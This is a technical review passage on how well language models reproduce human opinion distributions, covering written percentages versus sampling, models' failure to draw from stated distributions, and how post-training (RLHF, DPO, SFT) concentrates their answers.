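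Because the gap is a ratio, it is a poor measure of how well a model samples. The sequences from GPT-3.5 and Opus are almost equally far from the human answers, at 0.318 and 0.325, yet Opus's gap is nearly five times as large because its written percentages are much more accurate. A model that wrote 25% for every option and then produced an evenly mixed string would have hardly any gap, even though its output would contain no information about the group's opinions. A model that wrote every group's exact percentages and sampled from them perfectly would have a written TV of 0 and a sequence TV of about 0.115, so its gap would be infinite.

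The gap also varies with the subject. Opus's gap was 25% on GlobalOpinionQA but about 66% on the books. GPT-3.5's gap on the books was negative because its sequences were slightly closer to the human ratings than its written percentages were.

The sequence is a fairly lenient test of simulation, since the model's earlier answers stay in its context and it can balance later ones against them. Meister and colleagues note that log-probabilities could replace the sequence in the formula. The gap would then be 56% for GPT-3.5, 103% for Llama 3 70B and 140% for GPT-4. These figures are closer to the gap a researcher would face when simulating a survey with separate calls, although they also include the effect of asking a different question.

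### What the better scores consist of

By October 2026, Liu and colleagues had repeated the comparison with newer models. They asked three open models to represent each of the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. For one of these, Qwen2.5-72B, written percentages improved the spread but hardly changed the top answer. The table gives the Wasserstein alignment score, the soft accuracy of the top answer and the normalized entropy. They measured the entropy without naming a country, and the human answers have an average entropy of 0.766.

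| Model | Alignment, log-probabilities | Alignment, written | Top answer, log-probabilities | Top answer, written | Entropy, log-probabilities | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.168 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.514 | 0.827 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.415 | 0.871 |

Writing percentages raises the alignment score of every model by 0.06 to 0.11. It changes the accuracy of the top answer by about 0.02 at most, and lowers it for Llama. So most of the improvement in Llama and OLMo also comes from the spread.

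The log-probability columns show the same pattern. OLMo is clearly worse than Qwen at picking a country's top answer, but it gets a better alignment score because its probabilities are less concentrated. A researcher who looked only at alignment would conclude that OLMo represents these countries better.

The written percentages are flatter than human opinion for all three models. Since these measures penalise flatness less than concentration, some of the advantage of written percentages may come from their flatness rather than from knowledge of particular countries.

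The same pattern appears in six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on Meister and colleagues' three datasets. When the prompt named the group, normalized entropy averaged 0.32 for log-probabilities, 0.85 for written percentages and 0.75 for people. The average TV was about 0.51 for log-probabilities and 0.29 for written percentages, close to GPT-4's 0.550 and 0.229, so the problem is not limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

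But the newer models differ considerably from one another. GPT-4.1's log-probabilities were the most concentrated of the six, with an entropy about 0.67 below the human value, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's entropy was only 0.25 below it. On OpinionQA, the log-probabilities of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.1-70B had TVs of about 0.34 and 0.37, slightly better than the uniform guess's 0.381. In the original benchmark, when the prompt only named the group, GPT-3.5's 0.339 was the only log-probability result better than the uniform guess on those questions.

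Newer models have not made written percentages much more accurate. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used only written percentages in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, citing the benchmark. On 144 World Values Survey questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.862, but GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored nearly as high.

### A comparison that includes repeated draws

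Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey of attitudes to science and health. They compared written percentages with five repeated draws and with a variation on repeated draws, in which the model answers each of five paraphrases of the question once. They reported the Wasserstein alignment score as a percentage.

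When the prompt named no group, the strongest model in each of five families scored an average of 80.1 for written percentages, 64.0 for repeated draws from the same prompt and 64.1 for draws from paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing therefore made almost no difference to the average score.

The small number of draws exaggerates the difference. For the 40/30/20/10 example group, a perfect sampler with five draws would average about 85 on this scale. Repeated draws fell 36 points short of a perfect score, and if the survey questions are similar to the example, chance accounts for around 15 of those points. The rest must come mainly from the models concentrating their answers on too few options and misjudging which answers people favour.

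Written percentages did not always score higher than repeated draws. On OpinionQA, OLMo-2-7B, the smallest of the five models, scored 65.4 with percentages and 72.3 with repeated draws, although percentages were much better for it on the World Values Survey. A weak model may lack the separate skill of writing out a plausible distribution, so a low score with written percentages does not prove that it has learned little about a group.

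Kambhatla and colleagues also used the human answers to some of the questions to fit a regression that predicts the share of people choosing an option from the share a model gives it. After this correction, the methods scored nearly the same on the remaining questions, at 84.6 for repeated draws and 85.1 for written percentages. The researchers conclude that the choice of model and method matters less once the correction is applied.

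Their results on the World Values Survey suggest a less flattering reason why the methods agree after correction. At least on this survey, the correction may have removed what the models contributed. When models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral wrote percentages without a named group, they scored 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8 before correction, and all three scored exactly 80.3 after it. They also had identical scores for high-income, middle-income and low-income respondents. This would happen if the regression ignored the models' percentages and returned the same prediction each time, perhaps an even split. The researchers also found that one to ten example distributions were usually enough to train the regression, which would not be surprising if it had so little to learn.

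### How stable written percentages are

A written distribution is generated text, so asking again may produce different numbers. Kambhatla and colleagues saw little variation between replies to their survey questions, so they averaged only three. Huang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, though on consumer choices rather than opinions. They asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to spread probability over 300 airports, restaurants or products, and sent each prompt up to 20 times at temperature 0.2.

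The most likely choices varied much less between replies than the less likely ones. Of the airports in the top five of either of two replies, 72% on average were in both. For a traveller leaving Atlanta, Llama-3.3-70B gave some probability to 15 airports in its first reply and to 43 across all 20 replies. This instability matters in a list of 300, where 37% to 40% of the probability lay outside the top five. It should matter less for a survey question with four options, which has no long list of rare answers.

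Different models gave very different distributions, even when each was fairly consistent with itself. Huang and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama on 20 descriptions of travellers, and the two agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, out of a maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Changing the traveller's age, education or departure airport, or omitting the description, produced average divergences of 0.13 to 0.33. Given sampling uncertainty, the largest of these overlap with the divergence between the two bigger Llama models, but the 8-billion-parameter model diverged from both by a clearly larger amount.

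Asking one model the same question 20 times can show that its percentages are reproducible, but not that they are accurate. If two models consistently give different percentages for the same group, at least one is wrong, and finding out which is closer requires comparing both with human answers.

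## Sampling from a distribution the model has been told

Researchers can test a model's ability to sample separately from its knowledge of a group by putting the percentages in the prompt and asking for one random answer drawn from them. If the prompt specifies 70% A and 30% B, and the model answers A in all of 200 calls, the failure can't be due to missing knowledge. The target is also exact, whereas survey percentages are estimates.

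Meister and colleagues tested this with a biased coin. They told a model the probability of heads, asked it to simulate a flip, and measured the probability it gave to the token for heads. That probability matched the odds it had been told poorly. When the model wrote a string of 30 flips, or stated the probabilities in text, its output was much closer. These two methods also do better on survey questions, but the coin test requires no knowledge of anybody's opinions.

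### One draw per call

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran this experiment on a larger scale. They gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and made 200 separate calls for each at temperature 1. The table shows six of them, and all figures are percentages except the total variation distance (TV). The seventh, another 70/30 split, gave the same result.

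| Target | Stated shares | GPT-4o's answers | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Two options | 70/30 | 100/0 | 0.30 |
| Three options | 50/30/20 | 98/2/1 (rounded) | 0.48 |
| First and last of five | 50/0/0/0/50 | 100/0/0/0/0 | 0.50 |
| Five unequal options | 40/30/15/10/5 | 100/0/0/0/0 | 0.60 |
| Five equal options | 20 each | 94 on one option | 0.74 |

On a 70/30 target, a model that always gives the majority answer has a TV of 0.30, so the 0.30 in the second row does not mean that GPT-4o did better there than on the harder targets.

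The instructions did affect GPT-4o's answers. In the fourth row, it never chose the three options with a stated share of zero. When Jang and colleagues swapped the shares, giving A 30% and B 70%, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. The stated percentages determined which answer it repeated but had no effect on how often it gave the others.

A model that behaved this way on the Pew question would answer "a great deal" in every call, even after reading that the group splits 40/30/20/10. Getting the same answer to a survey question in every call is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about the minority views.

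### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

It is fair to expect random answers from a model that computes the same probabilities every time, because the software picks each answer at random using those probabilities. As Jang and colleagues point out, the model only has to give A a probability of 70% and B 30%. GPT-4o's probabilities were wrong before the software picked anything.

The size of the error can be worked out from the softmax function. If the model gives A and B the scores z_A and z_B, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is

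$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

For a 70/30 split at temperature 1, the gap between the scores should be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75. With that gap, GPT-4o would choose B about once in 2.5 million calls at temperature 1, and about once in 1,600 calls at temperature 2, the highest OpenAI's service allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17.

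The same calculation gives a different temperature for each of the four targets whose gaps they measured.

| Target | Measured gap | Correct gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 0.51 | about 7 |
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 0.85 | about 17 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | 0.29 | over 55 |
| 50/0/0/0/50 | 9.21 | 0 | none is high enough |

The gaps compare only the two highest-scoring options, so even these temperatures might leave the other options' shares wrong. Stating the 70/30 target had also widened the gap between A and B, which was 6.50 without that instruction.

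Such high temperatures would also ruin the rest of the output. At a temperature of 17, a token that scores 30 points below the top letter would still have about 17% of that letter's weight. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so nearly every reply would be nonsense. Even when Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature only to between 2.5 and 10 in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, the models increasingly failed to put their number in the required format, and the numbers still did not follow the target distribution.

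An evaluator who can see the probabilities can avoid the nonsense by rescaling only those of the valid answers. Meister and colleagues did this for the coin, and it reduced the error. However, they fitted the temperature to the known answer, as they did in their survey tests. One temperature can correct every coin only if each gap is too large by the same factor, which is not true of GPT-4o's gaps in the table.

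Arabi and colleagues found an error that changing the temperature could not correct. They told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature can bring that down towards 0.5 but never below it. On 100 targets from five families of distributions, choosing the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of the model's excess TV, the part of its error that a perfect sampler would not have. Using a single temperature of 2.76 for all targets removed 13%.

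### Prompts for a draw and prompts for a description

GPT-4o may have interpreted the request for a random draw as a request for the most likely answer. Jang and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing ten prompts on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, five equally likely options, and two uneven splits over five options. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call.

| Prompt for a single draw | Mean TV |
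|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's earlier answers and how far they were from the target | 0.47 |
| Apologises for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Describes the problem as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names mode collapse and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Gives 20 shuffled example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Tells the model to simulate a draw silently, step by step | 0.43 |
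| Has the model write out a sampling algorithm and follow it | 0.48 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 0.54 on these five targets, and most of the prompts did barely better than that. GPT-4o would have done far better by ignoring the stated percentages and choosing every option equally often, which would score about 0.20 on average.

The step-by-step prompt's score of 0.43 comes mainly from the fair coin, where the TV fell from 0.475 to 0.11. The prompt did not improve the TV on the 70/30 target. Naming the problem reduced the TV on that target to 0.125 but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on one of the five-option targets. Even prompts that explained the fault had little effect, so a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of the error.

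The written-out algorithm for a 70/30 target has the model think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number is below 0.70. GPT-4o followed this rule in all 200 calls, but it answered A every time because the numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. On two of the five-option targets, it also often failed to follow the rule, giving the answer that matched its number in 37.5% of calls on one and 20% on the other.

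The other two prompts asked the model to describe the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 example draws or as probabilities. Both had a mean TV of 0.03. For the probabilities prompt, Jang and colleagues used ordinary software to draw 200 answers from the probabilities the model wrote, and chance alone would produce an error of about 0.03 in a sample of that size.

The prompt contained the percentages, so a model could copy them into its answer. GPT-4o's success confirms that it read the target correctly, which the control experiment requires, but it is not evidence that the model can estimate a real group's opinions.

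The list of 20 is not a set of random draws either. Jang and colleagues made ten lists for each target, and the values came in almost the same order each time. For the fair coin, the model tended to alternate between heads and tails. When they asked for a one-item list, the collapse returned, with TVs between 0.30 and 0.60 on four targets. With five items, no TV was above 0.20. GPT-4o evidently arranges the items to fit the stated proportions, which it can do only when one reply contains several items.

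That arrangement helps explain why the 30-answer sequences in Meister and colleagues' benchmark did better than the raw log-probabilities. But a researcher who kept only the first answer from each list would get nearly the same answer every time.

### Favourite numbers and positions

When the target is uneven, GPT-4o settles on the option with the largest share. It also favours one option when all are equally likely. Jang and colleagues asked it for random values without any persona or survey question. It chose 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, heads in 85% of coin flips, and G in 47% of calls for a letter. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o never gave it, but chose 37 in 52% of calls.

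Gu and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found similar preferences in Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including for 7 and 42. They suggest that these numbers are common in the training data. The order of the options also affected the models' choices. When asked to choose uniformly from the moves "left, right, up, down, fire", models preferred "up". When the list was "up, down, left, right, fire", they preferred "left" and "right". Gemini models that wrote multiple-choice questions tended to put the correct answer at C. In each of these three cases, the third option was among those favoured.

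Such a preference could distort a survey result in a way that looks like an opinion. If a group is evenly split but the model tends to pick the third option, the model's answers will appear to lean towards whichever view the pollster put third. An evaluator can check for this by changing the order of the options.

Gu and colleagues also tested a case where predictable choices do harm. They told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, explained why the probabilities should be equal, and made 1,024 independent calls. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the model chose evenly, the attack would succeed 75% of the time. It would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

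### Larger and newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated their main tests on five other models. The table gives each model's favourite number from 1 to 100 and its mean TV on the five targets they used to compare prompts.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Mean TV, single draws | Mean TV, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
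| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly better than GPT-4o. In 200 calls, it produced 59 different numbers between 1 and 100, compared with 15 for GPT-4o and about 87 for a perfect sampler. On the 70/30 target, its TV was 0.13, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o. Yet its average TV over the five targets is still worse than the roughly 0.20 it would get by choosing every option equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the number 47 in all 200 calls. The collapse varies so much between developers' models that one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

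Every model's lists of 20 matched the targets almost exactly. A TV of 0.00 is better than random sampling would achieve, since 200 perfect random draws would miss these targets by about 0.04 on average. These models also appear to construct their lists to fit the targets.

Gu and colleagues also looked at model size. They asked two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro for random digits, random fractions and numbers from a normal distribution. For each target, they calculated the probability that a perfect sampler would miss by at least as much as the model did. A probability below 5% usually counts as failure. Every model failed on all three targets, and the highest probability was about 2 in 10^42.

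These figures rule out chance but do not measure how bad the samples are, because the probability also shrinks as the number of draws grows. With 1,024 draws, a coin that landed on heads 55% of the time would also fail the test, although its TV from a fair coin would be only 0.05. The test on the servers gives a better idea of the size of the problem.

Reasoning did not solve the problem either. Gu and colleagues found that models often described the target distribution correctly in their chain of thought, then made a biased choice. Qwen3 did worse with reasoning turned off, always answering 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. In the base models they tested, the probabilities of the ten digits were much closer to even, which suggests that post-training contributes to the collapse.

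The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Given how much GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4o, anyone planning a simulation with a later model would need to test it directly. The test requires only a stated target distribution and a few hundred calls.

### Supplying the randomness from outside

Models do much better when the prompt includes a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and asked it to choose from seven colours with equal probability. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple. For a group whose answers split 40/30/20/10, a model could use the same method and answer "a great deal" for numbers up to 0.40, "some" for numbers from 0.40 to 0.70, and so on.

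When each call included a new random number, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for random digits. Converting the numbers to a normal distribution is harder and required 8 billion parameters. These models can therefore calculate the right answer from a source of randomness, but they cannot produce the randomness themselves. GPT-4o's narrow range of "random" fractions suggests that it has the same limitation.

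A similar result holds for seeds, the starting values from which a program generates numbers that look random. Gu and colleagues put the code of such a program in the prompt, with a different seed in each call, and had the models work through the calculation without running the code. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, and Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. When the models had to choose their own seeds, they chose some seeds more often than others, and the bias returned.

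When Gemini models could run code, they wrote suitable code for a random draw, but the execution environment apparently started from the same seed each time, so separate calls produced the same result. The draws became reliable only when the prompt instructed the model to use the current time as the seed, and Gemini 2.5 did not always follow that instruction. Calls made at nearly the same moment could still share a seed.

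*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs no outside source of randomness. Arabi and colleagues, who cite it as a method that can improve sampling from stated distributions, say the prompt has the model write a seed string before it makes its draw. A string might work where a single number does not, because the whole string can vary even when each character is fairly predictable. Suppose a model writes 20 characters, and the most likely character at each step has a probability of 90%. It will write the most likely character at every step in only 12% of calls (0.9^20). If the model can then calculate an answer from the whole string, the variation between strings carries over to the answer.

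A related experiment by Arabi and colleagues suggests that the calculation is essential. They put a random string at the start of the prompt for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but did not ask the model to calculate anything from it. The median excess TV was 0.546 with a new string in each call and 0.542 with the same string every time, so varying the string did not help. The experiment used a different method and a very small model, so it is weak evidence about how well Misaki and Akiba's prompt works on large models.

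A model can also use its earlier draws to correct later ones. When Gu and colleagues included all the previous draws in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to an even distribution over the ten digits, partly by avoiding digits it had recently chosen. The draws were therefore not independent. When the prompt included only the last draw, the model tended to jump back and forth between 7 and the digits 1 and 2. Asking for all 1,024 values in one reply also gave fairly even results in some cases, but the values sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten, and the model often wrote too many or too few.

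None of these ways of using earlier draws worked well for the normal distribution. To balance ten equal shares, the model may only need to notice which digits are missing, but for a normal distribution it has to keep track of many unequal shares. Opinion distributions are somewhere between the two, with few options but unequal shares.

### Small models also fail to write the distribution

Asking for written percentages avoids the sampling problem only if the model can write them correctly, and Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct often could not. They first described random processes to the model, such as counting attempts until the first success, and asked it to name the distribution and its parameters. For five of six common families, it was right for 90% to 100% of the targets. But its draws from those five families were far off, with a median excess TV of 0.37 to 0.82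 depending on the family.

They then asked the model to list possible outcomes with their probabilities, this time mostly for less familiar distributions, such as the highest roll of several dice. With one published version of this prompt, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero for 46 of the 100 targets and listed only impossible outcomes for another 14. Even the lists their program could read had a median TV of 0.71 from the target. The most favourable test combined ten lists per target and gave an excess TV of 0.518, only slightly better than the 0.589 for the model's direct draws.

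The test was harder than writing percentages for a survey question. The prompt asked for only five outcomes, so the list could not match a distribution spread over many more. The model also had to calculate the probabilities from a formula or a description, whereas GPT-4o could copy them from the prompt. Part of the 0.71 may therefore reflect poor arithmetic or the format of the list. Arabi and colleagues add that the inventors of this kind of prompt tested it on much larger models and reported that its benefits grow with model size.

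Even so, naming, writing and sampling a distribution are evidently separate abilities, and a model can have the first without the other two.

Arabi and colleagues also applied the stated-target test to real opinions. They gave the same small model the actual answer percentages of people in a particular country, taken from GlobalOpinionQA, and asked for one draw. At the best of four temperatures, the median excess TV was still 0.25. In Meister and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 had to estimate such percentages itself, and its written answers had an average TV of 0.279 on GlobalOpinionQA. The questions and measures differ somewhat, but the small model's error in sampling from percentages it was given is about as large as GPT-4's error in estimating them.

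## How post-training concentrates a model's answers

When told to answer A 70% of the time, GPT-4o answered A every time, because the gap between its scores for A and B was about 17 times too large. Post-training is probably a major cause of such oversized gaps. In most direct comparisons, a post-trained model spreads its answers less than the base model it came from, although base models do not sample accurately either.

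Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example replies. In preference training, they train it to produce the kinds of reply that human raters preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by fitting a reward model, which scores replies, and then training the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

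### How a small difference in reward becomes a large majority

For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the starting model's probability of giving reply y, and r(y) the reward for that reply. RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm turns this expression into −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant, where

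$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π* itself. In other words, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales.

Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 between answers A and B, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e, or 4.1, a split of about 80/20. With β = 0.05, the odds are 1.5 × e², and the split is 92/8. If B's reward were higher by 0.1 instead, the splits would be 36/64 and 17/83. The model therefore concentrates on the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer was less likely at the start. If the two rewards are equal, the split stays at 60/40 for any value of β.

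Differences in reward can come from disagreement among the raters. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the odds that a rater prefers A to B are e^(r_A − r_B). If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best model then moves from 60/40 to 99/1. The reward model has recorded the raters' disagreement correctly, and training has still removed nearly all of the minority's answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the same warning about slight majorities in pooled ratings. (They use β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.)

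The formula can also produce gaps as large as GPT-4o's. Reward training adds (r_A − r_B)/β to the gap between two scores. If GPT-4o had started with the correct gap of 0.85 for a 70/30 split, a reward difference of 1.4 with β = 0.1 would have raised the gap to about the measured 14.75. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's actual rewards and penalty may have been different.

The KL penalty does little to stop a model from dropping answers altogether. If a starting model splits 40/30/20/10, always giving its top answer incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/0.4), or 0.92β, which is only 0.09 units of reward when β = 0.1. The KL divergence would be infinite if measured in the other direction, from the starting model to the trained one, because the trained model gives zero probability to answers that the starting model sometimes gave. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)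 describes the first direction, the "reverse" KL, as mode-seeking, meaning that a model can concentrate on one likely answer and leave out others. SFT minimises the "forward" KL, which pushes a model to cover every answer in its training data.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reverse direction of the penalty when the model can't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly, and suggests that a forward objective could in principle avoid it. But according to Skobelev and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found that common reward setups can lead to concentrated optima with either direction. Changing the direction may therefore not be enough to prevent mode collapse.

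### Raters' taste for familiar text

Even if all the valid answers to a question are equally good, raters may not reward them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and that this typicality bias enters the reward. Their model of the reward is

$$r(y) = r_{true}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y) + \text{noise}$$

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the weight raters give to typicality. Putting this into the formula for the best model gives

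$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{true}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels out. Any positive α then raises the starting probabilities to a power γ above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With α and β both at 0.1, γ is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 and turns a 60/40 split into 69/31.

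To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

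These estimates support a positive α, but part of α may reflect a legitimate preference, because two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. For example, a clearly written reply may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates are also of little use for predicting how much sharpening to expect. They are based on the average log-probability per token and HelpSteer's rating scale, so they can't simply be put into the formula with a developer's β.

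Typicality bias alone would make the favourite answer more dominant without changing which answer it is. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) provides evidence on this by asking models for a random whole number. Ansari computed the probability of each number directly, adding up its common spellings, so the results were free of sampling noise. For numbers from 1 to 30, the post-trained model was further from an even distribution than its base model in all 15 pairs that gave usable answers, with TV increasing by 0.115 to 0.831.

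The favourite number also changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. The base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share of the probability, while the post-trained version gave it 99.96%. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, but its post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99.3%. Post-trained models also avoided round numbers. In the range from 1 to 30, they typically gave 10 and 20 only 6% of an even share, whereas base models gave them slightly more than an even share.

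Typicality bias therefore can't be the whole explanation for number choice. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows other influences through r_true. People who write or rate example replies may think that 17 looks more random than 20, and that preference would change which number the model favours. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompts differed. The base models saw two solved examples, while the post-trained models continued a chat reply that began with "Answer:".

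Zhang and colleagues' account better explains why a model that can't vary its answers can often still write accurate percentages. Sharpening pushes a model towards its most likely reply to a prompt. For a request to name one US state, that reply is a single popular state, and models kept returning California and Texas. For a request to list states with probabilities, the most likely reply is a plausible list. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten such replies, were close to how often each state is named in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

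### Supervised fine-tuning can be enough

SFT involves no reward, and whether it narrows a model depends largely on the examples. The training loss for each example is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the reply shown. If the Pew question about company data appeared 100 times with answers split 40/30/20/10, a model that matched those proportions would have the lowest average loss. If the question appeared once, with the answer "some", the lowest loss would come from giving "some" a probability of 1. Dierking and colleagues make the same point about training on a single target reply.

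Even a few example answers per question help a lot. If a model learned exactly the shares it saw in n randomly chosen answers, its expected collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) would be C + (1 − C)/n, where C is the group's collision probability. The example group has a C of 0.30, so the model's expected value would be 1 with one answer, 0.37 with ten and 0.307 with 100.

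Real models behave less simply because they carry over what they learn from one question to another. Skobelev and colleagues break the expected difference between the model's collision probability and the group's into three parts. Random variation between training runs and the square of the average error both increase concentration. The third part depends on how the average error lines up with the group's distribution, and it can increase or reduce concentration. For example, it can favour too much variety if the model starts with a nearly flat distribution. In experiments with small models trained on artificial languages, where the correct probabilities were known, they found both too little variety and too much. They conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency to collapse.

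Dierking and colleagues trained models on deliberately one-sided examples. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six value dimensions, one side at a time. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two topics the researchers had kept out of the training data. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 also made the trained side increasingly dominant.

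The models also became harder to steer. When instructed to take the opposite perspective, they increasingly gave the answer of the side they had been trained on, and a weaker penalty in RLHF or DPO made this worse. Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell which action expressed the requested perspective. Further training on recognising the perspectives restored much of the models' ability to follow the instruction.

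This matters for steered opinion tests because a model with this kind of damage would represent the group named in the prompt poorly even if it sampled perfectly. However, Dierking and colleagues recorded only which side had the higher probability, so a 51/49 split counted the same as 100/0. Their results are therefore mainly about the direction of a model's answers and less about their spread. They also caution that companies' post-training combines many objectives and is not one-sided in this way.

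### Comparing models before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues tested base models on the task that GPT-4o had failed, which was to draw single answers from a stated distribution. They used three families of small open models and the same five targets as in their comparison of prompts. The table gives the TV from the target, where lower is better.

| Model | Mean, base | Mean, post-trained | 70/30 target, base | 70/30 target, post-trained |
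|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Post-training made the average worse in every family. According to Jang and colleagues, the public description of Mistral's post-training mentions SFT but no RLHF, so the decline does not require reinforcement learning. Llama is an exception on the 70/30 target, where post-training brought it very close to the stated shares.

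Post-training made Llama's separate answers match the targets less closely, but it made Llama slightly better at giving answers in the right proportions within one reply. When Llama wrote lists of 20 example draws, the average TV over the five targets was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the post-trained one.

The Allen Institute for AI has released its OLMo-2 model at every stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could see when the error grew. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. SFT and DPO raised the error by about the same amount, and the final stage raised it less. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so we can't tell from these figures how much DPO or reinforcement learning would raise the error on its own.

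The base models also had an advantage because their prompt included three solved examples, while the post-trained models got only the chat-style request. To remove this advantage, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's and added different fractions of the result to the base model's weights.

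| Fraction of the update added | OLMo-2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
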